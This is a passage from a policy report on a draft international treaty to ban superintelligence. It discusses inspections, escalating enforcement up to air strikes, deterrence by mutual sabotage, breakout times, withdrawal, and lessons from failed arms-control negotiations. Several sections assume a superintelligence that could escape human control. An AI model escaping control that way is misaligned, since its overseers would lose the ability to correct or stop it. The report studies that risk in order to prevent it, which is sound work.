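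Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country, which has no right to refuse. In almost thirty years, no party has ever done so. Governments may fear the embarrassment of a false accusation or a challenge in return. The rule may still deter some cheating, but a superintelligence treaty should not depend on it. Routine visits would be less awkward because they require no accusation.

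The draft treaty has a weaker procedure for challenge inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use its satellites and spies, and would have inspectors at the other's declared data centres. But challenge inspections would be most useful for finding hidden data centres, and these inspections would need the suspected country's consent. Negotiators could fix this by adopting the Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, and by adding other countries to the council.

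Even good inspection rules do not guarantee that governments will be honest. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the large stockpile it declared, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Inspectors had confirmed that the declared weapons were destroyed, but could not confirm that the declaration was complete. Governments searching for hidden chips would face the same problem.

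The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a state can hide when a treaty has no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it secretly expanded its programme after signing. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not visit the site to confirm it. They learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

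Inspectors might have missed some of this anyway, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons, partly for this reason and partly to protect its commercial and defence secrets. Large AI training runs resemble chemical weapons production because both need industrial sites that inspectors can find and visit. AI research is closer to biology, since the same small laboratory can do permitted or forbidden work. The Soviet programme was enormous, yet it stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, until an insider left. A secret AI research project could have a hundredth of the staff, and if AI agents did most of the work, far fewer people could reveal it.

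## Enforcement, decision-making and how long a ban could last

Once inspectors or an informant expose a violation, governments have to stop it before the violator builds superintelligence. If a company broke the rules on its own, its government could close the project under national law. Enforcement is harder when a government breaks the treaty itself or protects a company that does.

### From a question to an air strike

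The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides for a series of increasingly severe responses.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The suspected state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days | Any party can start it |
| Ruling | The Executive Council can order extra monitoring or make the violator give up hardware | The council, by consensus |
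| Economic pressure | Trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans | The council can call for sanctions; governments impose them |
| Appeal to the United Nations | The Security Council considers sanctions or force | The Security Council, subject to vetoes |
| "Protective Actions" | Cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, or military strikes on AI hardware | Any party with "credible evidence" |

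Export controls would apply from the start to every country outside the treaty. Under an earlier version of the draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, members could normally buy AI chips from one another. They could buy chip-making equipment only after officials had assessed the risk that the buyer would divert it or leave the treaty. Non-members' requests would normally be denied. These controls would limit how many chips a country can add, but would not affect the chips it already has.

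Article XII covers the last step, the use of force. The *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says members could use force only in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

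Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty could leave all this unstated, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think a clear threat deters better and clear limits make abuse harder. But the council reviews an attack only afterwards, so a mistaken government might destroy a lawful data centre before anyone could check its evidence.

### Whether such an attack would be legal

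Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The Charter's two main exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs" and action that the Security Council authorises.

Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so quickly, and do so much harm, that states may have to act first. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test, from a nineteenth-century dispute between the United States and Britain, requires the need for force to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Force against a training run would rarely meet this test, because the country responsible might intend no attack and experts might disagree about whether the resulting model would be dangerous.

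In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues cite later cases, including the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states do attack weapons programmes, but do not establish a legal right to do so.

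Members of the treaty could try to consent to such attacks in advance. The African Union's members, for example, gave the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide and other grave crimes. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent remains valid if the government later objects. Countries outside the treaty would not have consented, and under Article 103 the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. Article XII therefore could not legalize an otherwise illegal attack on a non-member.

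The Security Council could authorise force, but a permanent member can veto measures against itself or a country it protects. In practice, the Council therefore could not authorise force against the United States or China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Sanctions are easier to impose, because governments can restrict their own trade without the Council's permission, within the limits of their trade agreements.

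### When the violator has nuclear weapons

A veto would matter less if other states were willing to break the law to prevent a catastrophe, but they would still have to consider nuclear retaliation. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that data centres are so closely tied to economic and military power that a limited strike on them might look like the start of a wider war.

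It may also be impossible to destroy enough of them. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A treaty that moved chips into fewer buildings would leave fewer targets, but it would not remove the danger of retaliation.

Against a great power, resuming the race is the more believable penalty. In the two-state game described earlier, a state that puts the danger at 5% gains 5 points by racing while its rival holds back. If the rival finds out in time and races too, the violator gets −4.5. If *q* is the chance of timely discovery, the expected value of cheating is 5(1 − *q*) − 4.5*q*, which is negative when *q* is above about 53%. Fairly good inspections would therefore deter the violator. If the violator put the danger at only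 1%, *q* would have to exceed 91%.

The threat to resume development is credible because the rival, too, does better by racing than by holding back alone. Carrying it out also requires no attack on anyone. But doing so would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, so the penalty works only as a deterrent.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states could restrain one another through threats of sabotage, even without a treaty. They argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could escape control or give the rival dominance. States would therefore disrupt their rivals' most dangerous projects, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally with physical strikes. A state that expected this would have little to gain by starting such a project. They called the result Mutual Assured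 AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like it may emerge by default.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: reaching the forbidden goal must require crossing it, rivals must be able to see the crossing, and everyone must know where the line is. The defender must also be able and willing to carry out its threat, the threatened harm must outweigh the gain from cheating, and the other side must respond to what it stands to gain or lose.

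Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this line comes very late, and that a laboratory can approach it gradually without taking any step that seems to justify an attack. The partial automation of research at Anthropic supports this objection. Rivals would also struggle to tell when a laboratory had crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware it needed. A government watching only chips and data centres could miss such an advance, or could mistake a new cloud service for a race to superintelligence and launch an attack.

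Sabotage might not stop a determined project, because developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the damage. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's analyst had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed but never halted them. A country that expected to gain world dominance might accept the delay, so its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

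In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Suspicious rivals would spy on and threaten each other anyway, and an agreed series of responses would give them time to back down. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene.

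Their point about ambiguity is reasonable for an attack that everyone would recognise once it happened, but less convincing for a laboratory that automates a little more of its work each month. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that this form of deterrence works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A decision-maker who had not understood it could mistake the sabotage of a training run for an unprovoked attack.

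Delaney puts a 70% chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance on China then carrying out effective sabotage, and a 60% chance on the United States backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the dynamic would slow AI by at least six months. The figures are personal guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the steps are largely independent, but they suggest that even someone who takes the theory seriously would not rely on it.

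Deterrence by sabotage also requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies its supporters might choose, although this would also help criminals steal powerful models. Mazarr instead recommends that countries promise not to attack and that they disperse, conceal and defend their AI facilities. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would justify a war. If countries followed this advice before agreeing to a ban, inspectors would have many more hidden sites to find.

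MIRI would set the red line earlier, at chip factories and large data centres, which are easier to see than research. A treaty could make that line public and give inspectors access to the sites. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a path to verified agreements, because governments are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage is more plausible as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for a treaty.

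### Who would decide

The treaty also needs someone to rule on violations and update its limits. Scher and colleagues would give this power to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would both have to agree. A technical body would run inspections and propose changes, which either country could veto. The two governments would fund the regular budget.

The earlier draft spread power more widely. Every party would have one vote in a conference that set policy and elected ten of the council's 15 members. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which would have no veto. If all members voted, eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection.

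The main arguments for a small council are that it could act quickly and that the United States and China dominate computing power. If all 193 UN members joined and voted equally, these two countries would together have only about 1% of the votes. Neither is likely to let a majority of other countries open its data centres or change its limits, so both would probably reject a treaty that gave them no special role.

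Equal voting has a better claim to legitimacy, because every country would have to obey the research ban and would suffer if superintelligence escaped control. Under the later draft, two governments could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, or agree to build superintelligence together, so smaller states would have reason to suspect that the ban protected a monopoly.

Requiring consensus would let either power block a ruling against itself, just as it could block an inspection. It could also weaken the ban over time. The technical body's director could lower a compute limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. A fixed limit allows more capable systems as methods improve, so a single veto could weaken the ban without a vote to relax it.

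Different decisions could have different voting rules. An accused government could lose its vote on its own case, and an emergency reduction in a limit could stand unless a large majority reversed it. Raising a limit could require the agreement of the United States, China and most other members. These rules would protect the two powers from a sudden relaxation that helped a rival, while making it harder for either to disable the treaty.

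### Breakout time

Enforcement also depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that abandoned the agreement would need to build a prohibited AI system. Other governments must notice the breach, agree on a response and make it work within that time.

Under the draft, most large data centres would stay where they are, so that people could keep using existing AI models. A government could therefore expel the inspectors and begin training at once. The table shows the minimum time for one training run if H100s run at 40% of their full speed.

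| H100s in use | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. A real breakout would also need experiments and would probably include failed runs, especially after years without practice. But training times are short compared with diplomacy. A state with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit, within the five days it would have to answer a complaint. Economic sanctions would usually take much longer to work.

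If governments instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would leave ample time for negotiation and sanctions. But the destruction would also end most current AI services and be very expensive. Replacing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, roughly $31,000. That figure is only a rough guide to the compensation owners might seek, because the chips differ in price and age.

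Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on strong inspections and a willingness to act. Their plan to gather chips in monitored sites would at least make them easier to disable. This is a reasonable compromise against a small state, but a breakout time of a few weeks is a serious weakness when the violator is a nuclear power that others would hesitate to attack.

Governments could lengthen it without destroying everything. Scher and colleagues mention remote switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's large clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Countries could put important hardware on neutral territory. Each method would give outsiders power over services that hospitals or banks might use, and hackers could try to exploit the switches. A licence that expires after several weeks would be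 less dangerous than an instant switch but would give a violator more time.

### Two ways an agreement loses a party

North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it wanted nuclear weapons, which the treaty forbade. It had joined in 1985 and announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the withdrawal and claimed that only one day of the required three months' notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its weapons despite Security Council sanctions.

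The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal because President Trump thought its terms were bad, not because it wanted a weapon the deal prohibited. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors were still reporting that it was keeping to the limits when Trump withdrew in May 2018. Iran began to exceed them the following year. American officials had estimated that the deal extended the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from a few months to about a year. By early 2023, their estimate was about twelve days.

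The draft superintelligence treaty is designed mainly for the North Korean case. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that left to race for superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. Its refusal would give other states a clear warning, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

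A withdrawal like the American one from the Iran deal is harder to guard against. That deal was a political arrangement that the Senate never approved, so a ratified treaty would have a firmer legal basis. But in 2019 the United States also left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was ratified and meant to last indefinitely, citing Russian violations. If the United States or China left a superintelligence ban, the other would probably not keep to it for long.

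A ban might have to last for decades. If it had a constant 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of lasting thirty years (0.97³⁰). Raising that to 50% would require cutting the yearly risk to about 2.3%. The United States would hold seven or eight presidential elections in those thirty years, and any new president could reconsider the treaty.

### Conditions for lifting the ban

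The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders may want solutions to mass unemployment, concentrated power and international instability before they end the ban, in addition to the conditions already described, such as a long record of success in alignment research. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but could prove too short.

The draft's operative text does not include these conditions or name anyone to certify that they have been met. In practice, the United States and China would decide whether to lift the ban, because they could amend the treaty by consensus. All parties could discuss the treaty's operation at a conference every three years, but the conference could not lift the ban. Meanwhile, the technical body could permit larger training runs for safety tests or medicine, unless the United States or China vetoed them.

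Separating the scientific judgment from the political one would be safer. A panel could publish the tests that alignment methods must pass, commission several groups to repeat them and record any dissent. Governments would then vote on whether to accept the remaining risk. If the UN's scientific panel made the scientific judgment, its members would need protection from governments and companies that wanted a particular answer. National parliaments could help judge public support, which the Statement on Superintelligence also requires.

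Even a careful procedure may not determine how the ban ends. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If they believed a rival was about to succeed, they might lift the ban out of fear, with none of the safety conditions met.

### What the ban would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that the ban would delay useful discoveries, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. They reply that people could keep today's models and researchers could still develop specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis. That would preserve a great deal, but researchers also use general-purpose models, which could improve very little under the ban. Anyone who expects better AI to cure major diseases soon will conclude that people would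 die because of the delay. These losses are justified if the danger is anywhere near the 10% that Scher and colleagues treat as unacceptable, but much harder to justify if the danger is tiny.

Surveillance would have a different kind of drawback. The earlier version of the draft would have allowed inspectors to monitor researchers' whereabouts. The later version drops that but still proposes placing auditors inside some organisations. According to its commentary, penalties may need to be severe, and a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence could be treated as a crime against humanity.

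Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. They reply that states already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that narrow rules, transparency and international control could limit abuse. The nuclear precedent does not fully answer this concern, because the US government can treat some nuclear information as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. AI research also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than bomb design does, so a similar rule could affect many more people.

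They also argue that the race poses a greater authoritarian danger than a ban would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A ban would give societies time to create institutions that could restrain such power. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see the ban as bringing in intrusive new powers now to prevent a tyranny that might never arrive.

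The two dangers could also combine, because governments would gather the world's AI hardware in a limited number of known sites, and a leader who later broke the treaty could seize the sites in their own country at once. Drafters could reduce the risk by requiring an independent court's approval for searches of researchers' homes and computers, and by making national surveillance powers expire unless parliaments renewed them. These safeguards would work best in countries that already have independent courts and parliaments. In China, which would have to be one of the first two members, the ruling party controls both.

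## What earlier failed negotiations left behind

A treaty with such strong powers of inspection and punishment could fail long before anyone had to enforce it. Failure here means that governments do not reach the agreement they publicly set out to negotiate, and it takes five forms.

| Form of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | Governments promise a conference but never hold it | The conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, planned for 2012 |
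| Collapse | The meeting ends without an agreed text | The Reykjavik summit, 1986 |
| Weak words | Governments adopt a text that falls far short of the aim | The UN declaration on human cloning, 2005 |
| Rejected text | Negotiators finish a detailed text, but a key state refuses it | The Baruch Plan for atomic energy, 1946 |
| Treaty never in force | Governments sign, but some of the necessary ratifications never come | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 |

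A planned conference can do harm even if it never takes place. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 2010 to hold the Middle East conference. It did not take place, and the resulting dispute contributed to the failure of the treaty's 2015 review conference.

A weakly worded agreement is the hardest form of failure to judge, because governments arrive with different aims. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, governments that hoped for voluntary pledges got most of what they wanted, while those that hoped for binding limits on emissions got almost nothing.

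### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch hardened an earlier plan by experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In Baruch's version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union would first have to accept a survey of its nuclear resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the great powers would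 keep their vetoes.

In December the Commission adopted a report that largely followed Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined" because there were several strong reasons for it. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack. American officials also thought they had time to wait. According to *The Baruch Plan*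 (1972), Wu's study for Congress, their estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. The first Soviet test came three years after the talks opened. Wu adds that American planners concentrated on a control system that would work and gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it.

Baruch made compromise harder by campaigning in public against the veto. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to retreat.

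After the Baruch Plan failed, an arms race followed, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The failed plan also gave advocates of war a set of demands. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States tell the Soviet Union to accept the plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities, but the United States never issued that ultimatum.

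The main constructive successor to the Baruch Plan was the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, calls the agency a weaker version of the authority the plan proposed and credits the plan with shaping later nuclear safeguards. The agency does not own the world's nuclear industry and had no power to reduce the American or Soviet arsenals.

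The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may have owed little to the talks of 1946. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* goes from the scientists' appeals of 1944 to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which opened four years of negotiations, without mentioning Baruch. The Soviet Union was sceptical of the speech at first. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that Moscow joined the talks to gain influence and scientific contacts, and to keep the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear energy. It even supported developing countries that opposed safeguards. None of this suggests that the debates of 1946 had persuaded Moscow to accept international control.

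### Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came closer to abolishing nuclear weapons in one weekend than the Atomic Energy Commission had in three years. In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed that all countries give up nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials took this for propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The Americans were poorly prepared when the two leaders met in Iceland that October. Secretary of State George Shultz had told Reagan that the Soviets were talking from "our script", but Gorbachev surprised the Americans with sweeping proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*.

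The summit broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev wanted limits that Reagan believed would kill the programme. Reagan wrote in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell" (quoted in Klein's account of the summit). The press called the meeting a failure, and each leader blamed the other.

Fourteen months after the Reykjavik summit, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-based missiles of intermediate range. The Soviet Union had insisted that any deal on these missiles also cover long-range weapons and missile defence. It dropped that condition in February 1987 and later agreed to scrap a newly deployed missile as well, according to a History News Network account based on documents of the time. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had also accepted inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors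 had long resisted. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, calls the summit "ultimately a failure" but says it provided a platform for further dialogue.

Reykjavik is the best evidence that a failed summit can help, because the records show that concessions made there were carried into a treaty. But the two governments had been negotiating over the missiles it covered, on and off, since 1981, and Gorbachev had a strong reason to want them removed regardless of the summit. He had reminded aides beforehand that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe were like a gun held to the Soviet Union's temple. The summit may have hastened a treaty that both sides would eventually have wanted. It did not lead to the abolition of nuclear weapons, which would have needed "an exceptional level of trust", according to the History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents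 on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* (2006).

### Landmines, 1995–96

In September 1995 governments met in Vienna to tighten the rules on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They could not agree and reconvened in Geneva, where in May 1996 they adopted new restrictions but no ban. The UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, expressed "deep disappointment". The convention's consensus rule has also slowed the talks on autonomous weapons.

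Support for a ban grew while the talks were going badly. The number of countries that wanted to outlaw landmines completely rose from 14 to 34 during the conference, according to the United Nations' *Further Restrictions on Anti-Personnel Land-Mines Adopted by Review Conference on Injurious Weapons* (1996). Campaigners used the breakdown in Vienna to attract reporters. They put on exhibitions at the town hall and in front of the cathedral, and French activists sent a huge pile of shoes to represent the legs that mines had blown off. Green Left's *NGOs continue anti land mine campaign* reports that the conference's chairman, Johan Molander, admitted that the failure had wasted time and money but thought it had helped to show that the old consensus in favour of landmines was broken.

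Canada announced a separate meeting on landmines as the Geneva talks ended. Fifty states took part in the meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, where the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for a treaty within a year. In December 1997, 122 countries signed one. Rutherford (1999) traces the process to a meeting during the Geneva conference early in 1996, so the official talks brought together the governments that would soon negotiate a treaty outside them.

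The organisers gave up on getting the largest military powers to sign. According to the Acronym Institute, delegates said privately during the treaty talks that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban. Weakening the text to suit the United States seemed pointless, since it would not have brought in China or Russia.

Events moved quickly after the official talks failed, but it is not clear how much the failure contributed. Voluntary groups had been campaigning for a ban since 1992, and the number of countries in favour more than doubled while the talks were still going on. Most of the 122 signatories declared their support only after the talks, but by then Canada was offering them a treaty to sign, so it is hard to separate the effect of the failure from the effect of the new forum.

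### Biological weapons and human cloning

Two negotiations in the following decade left much less behind. In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add the inspections the convention lacked. More than 50 states regularly attended. After six and a half years they had a complete text from the chairman, but on 25 July 2001 the American delegate announced that the United States would not support it. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks then broke down. Some observers doubted that the talks would have succeeded even with American support, because several governments wanted to weaken the convention and were holding out for changes to the text.

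The remaining states could have finished the protocol without the United States. That same summer, other governments had decided to press on with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after the United States rejected it. But the negotiators did not want to "do a Kyoto", according to *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward* (Rissanen, 2001). They then failed even to agree on a report of their work, because they could not settle how to describe the American rejection. Without a report, they lost language that a later conference might have used, according to *AHG Stumbles on Its Report* (Rissanen, 2001).

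Then in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether. The uproar forced delegates to suspend the convention's review conference for almost a year, according to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The Scientist's *Beefing up the Bio Weapons Convention* reports that experts began meeting again in August 2003. But a decade after the collapse, the convention still had no inspectors.

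The UN cloning talks failed even though nearly all governments opposed reproductive cloning, which results in the birth of a cloned human being. France and Germany proposed a convention against it in 2001. Another group of states, including the United States, also wanted to ban therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos for medical research. Several countries with such research programmes refused. Arsanjani writes in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* that the negotiations lasted three and a half years and became emotionally charged.

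In November 2004 the UN committee negotiating a convention on human cloning gave it up and worked on a declaration instead, to avoid a divisive vote. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The British delegate, who voted against it, said the Assembly had missed the chance of a convention on reproductive cloning because some states would not accept that others wanted to permit therapeutic cloning. Britain did not intend to change its policy (UN News, 2005). No global treaty has followed, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* describes the declaration as mostly "of little consequence".

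The cloning talks show how a demand for a wider ban can prevent a narrower one that almost everyone would accept. Supporters of the wider ban might answer that a narrow treaty would have made research cloning look legitimate. But the talks produced neither treaty, and countries that allowed research cloning could continue it.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Governments arrived at the Copenhagen climate conference planning to extend and strengthen the Kyoto Protocol, which bound rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Their draft was very long and full of brackets around disputed wording. When it became clear they could not finish it, a few countries wrote a short accord on the spot, as Barrett (2015) recounts. It set a goal for limiting global warming and invited countries to submit pledges that were not legally binding. Deadlock between the United States and China was a major cause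 of the failure, according to ECIU's *Climate change negotiations* (2015). A case study by the Harvard Kennedy School quotes Farhana Yamin, who worked with small island states at the conference, calling it a "diplomatic disaster of epic proportions".

Six years later, the Paris Agreement kept the method of the improvised accord. Each country would choose its own target, but all would report their progress and revise their pledges regularly. Good Authority's *People think that the Copenhagen climate talks failed* (2015) calls Copenhagen "a tremendous success" because it largely ended the search for a treaty that would impose cuts on countries. The article appeared while delegates were still negotiating in Paris, so its verdict did not depend entirely on hindsight.

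This looks more like a success when judged as diplomacy than when judged by its effect on the climate. In *The Paris Agreement*, Falkner (2016) credits governments with recognising that nobody can force a major power into drastic emissions cuts, but finds it far from clear that the agreement can deliver the cuts the world needs. The Copenhagen pledges support this doubt. A study described in Fast Company Middle East's *In 2009, 34 countries set emissions reduction targets. More than half failed* found that 19 of 34 countries with targets for 2020 did not fully meet them.

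### Why some failures led to agreements

An agreement of some kind followed four of the six failures, but governments always had to give up part of the original aim.

| Failed attempt | Later agreement | Delay | What governments gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Over 10 years | Nuclear disarmament and international ownership |
| Reykjavik | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 14 months | Abolition, and the link to missile defence |
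| Landmines | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | 19 months | The participation of the largest military powers |
| Biological weapons protocol | None within ten years | – | – |
| Cloning convention | None within ten years | – | – |
| Copenhagen | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 6 years | Binding limits on emissions |

Technical preparation does not explain the difference. By the end of 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved its scientists' findings on how to control nuclear materials (*First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, 1946), and the following year it drew up 21 detailed proposals on inspection. The negotiators on biological weapons had an entire protocol. Both efforts failed, while the Americans went to Reykjavik with little idea of what Gorbachev would propose. Preparation seems to help mainly after leaders have decided they want a deal. The missile treaty took only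 14 months partly because diplomats already knew the subject thoroughly.

Contact between leaders has a better record where an agreement needs rival great powers. Reagan and Gorbachev kept negotiating after Reykjavik, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their climate targets together in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. Oppenheimer complained that in 1946 the United States had relied on UN forums without real diplomatic power instead of approaching the Soviet Union directly at the highest level. But leaders who want an agreement are also more likely to keep meeting, so the contact may reflect their willingness rather than cause the agreement.

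The landmine treaty was possible because an alternative forum was ready and enough governments were willing to proceed without the states that objected. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could have done the same but chose not to. A 1998 European protocol already prohibited human cloning among its parties, but nobody turned it into a worldwide treaty. Climate negotiators did not need a new forum because their conference met every year, however the last one had gone.

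Changes of government have helped some negotiations and hurt others. Rosenberg writes in *Allergic Reaction* that American administrations of both parties had supported stronger rules against biological weapons since the early 1970s. But the new Bush administration rejected the protocol in 2001, and the Obama administration announced in 2009 that it would not try to revive the talks. Britain's new Labour government backed a landmine ban within weeks of taking office in 1997. Eisenhower's nuclear initiative followed his arrival in office and Stalin's death. There was no change of government between the Reykjavik summit and the missile treaty, though Gorbachev had come to power only the year before the summit.

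The successful negotiators were more alike in how they dealt with the obstacle that had stopped them. Gorbachev set aside the dispute over missile defence, Canada's coalition stopped requiring consensus, and climate negotiators let countries choose their own targets. In the cloning talks, by contrast, governments kept arguing over research cloning until they gave up on the convention. In the talks on biological weapons, nobody found a way to satisfy the United States or to proceed without it.

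This explanation is partly true by definition, since a deadlock cannot end unless something changes, and it does not predict which concession will be acceptable. But it distinguishes concessions that preserve most of the benefit from those that do not. The landmine treaty protected people in the countries that joined, even without the great powers. Eisenhower's programme spread peaceful nuclear technology while the arms race that Baruch had hoped to prevent continued, and Summerscales notes that some countries that received such help later built nuclear weapons.

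### How much six cases can prove

Six cases are too few to separate these causes. The four possible explanations (preparation, contact, another forum and a change of government) can each be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and six cases leave at least ten of them untested. The labels are also uncertain, because historians could reasonably disagree about whether Copenhagen was well prepared or whether annual climate conferences count as another forum.

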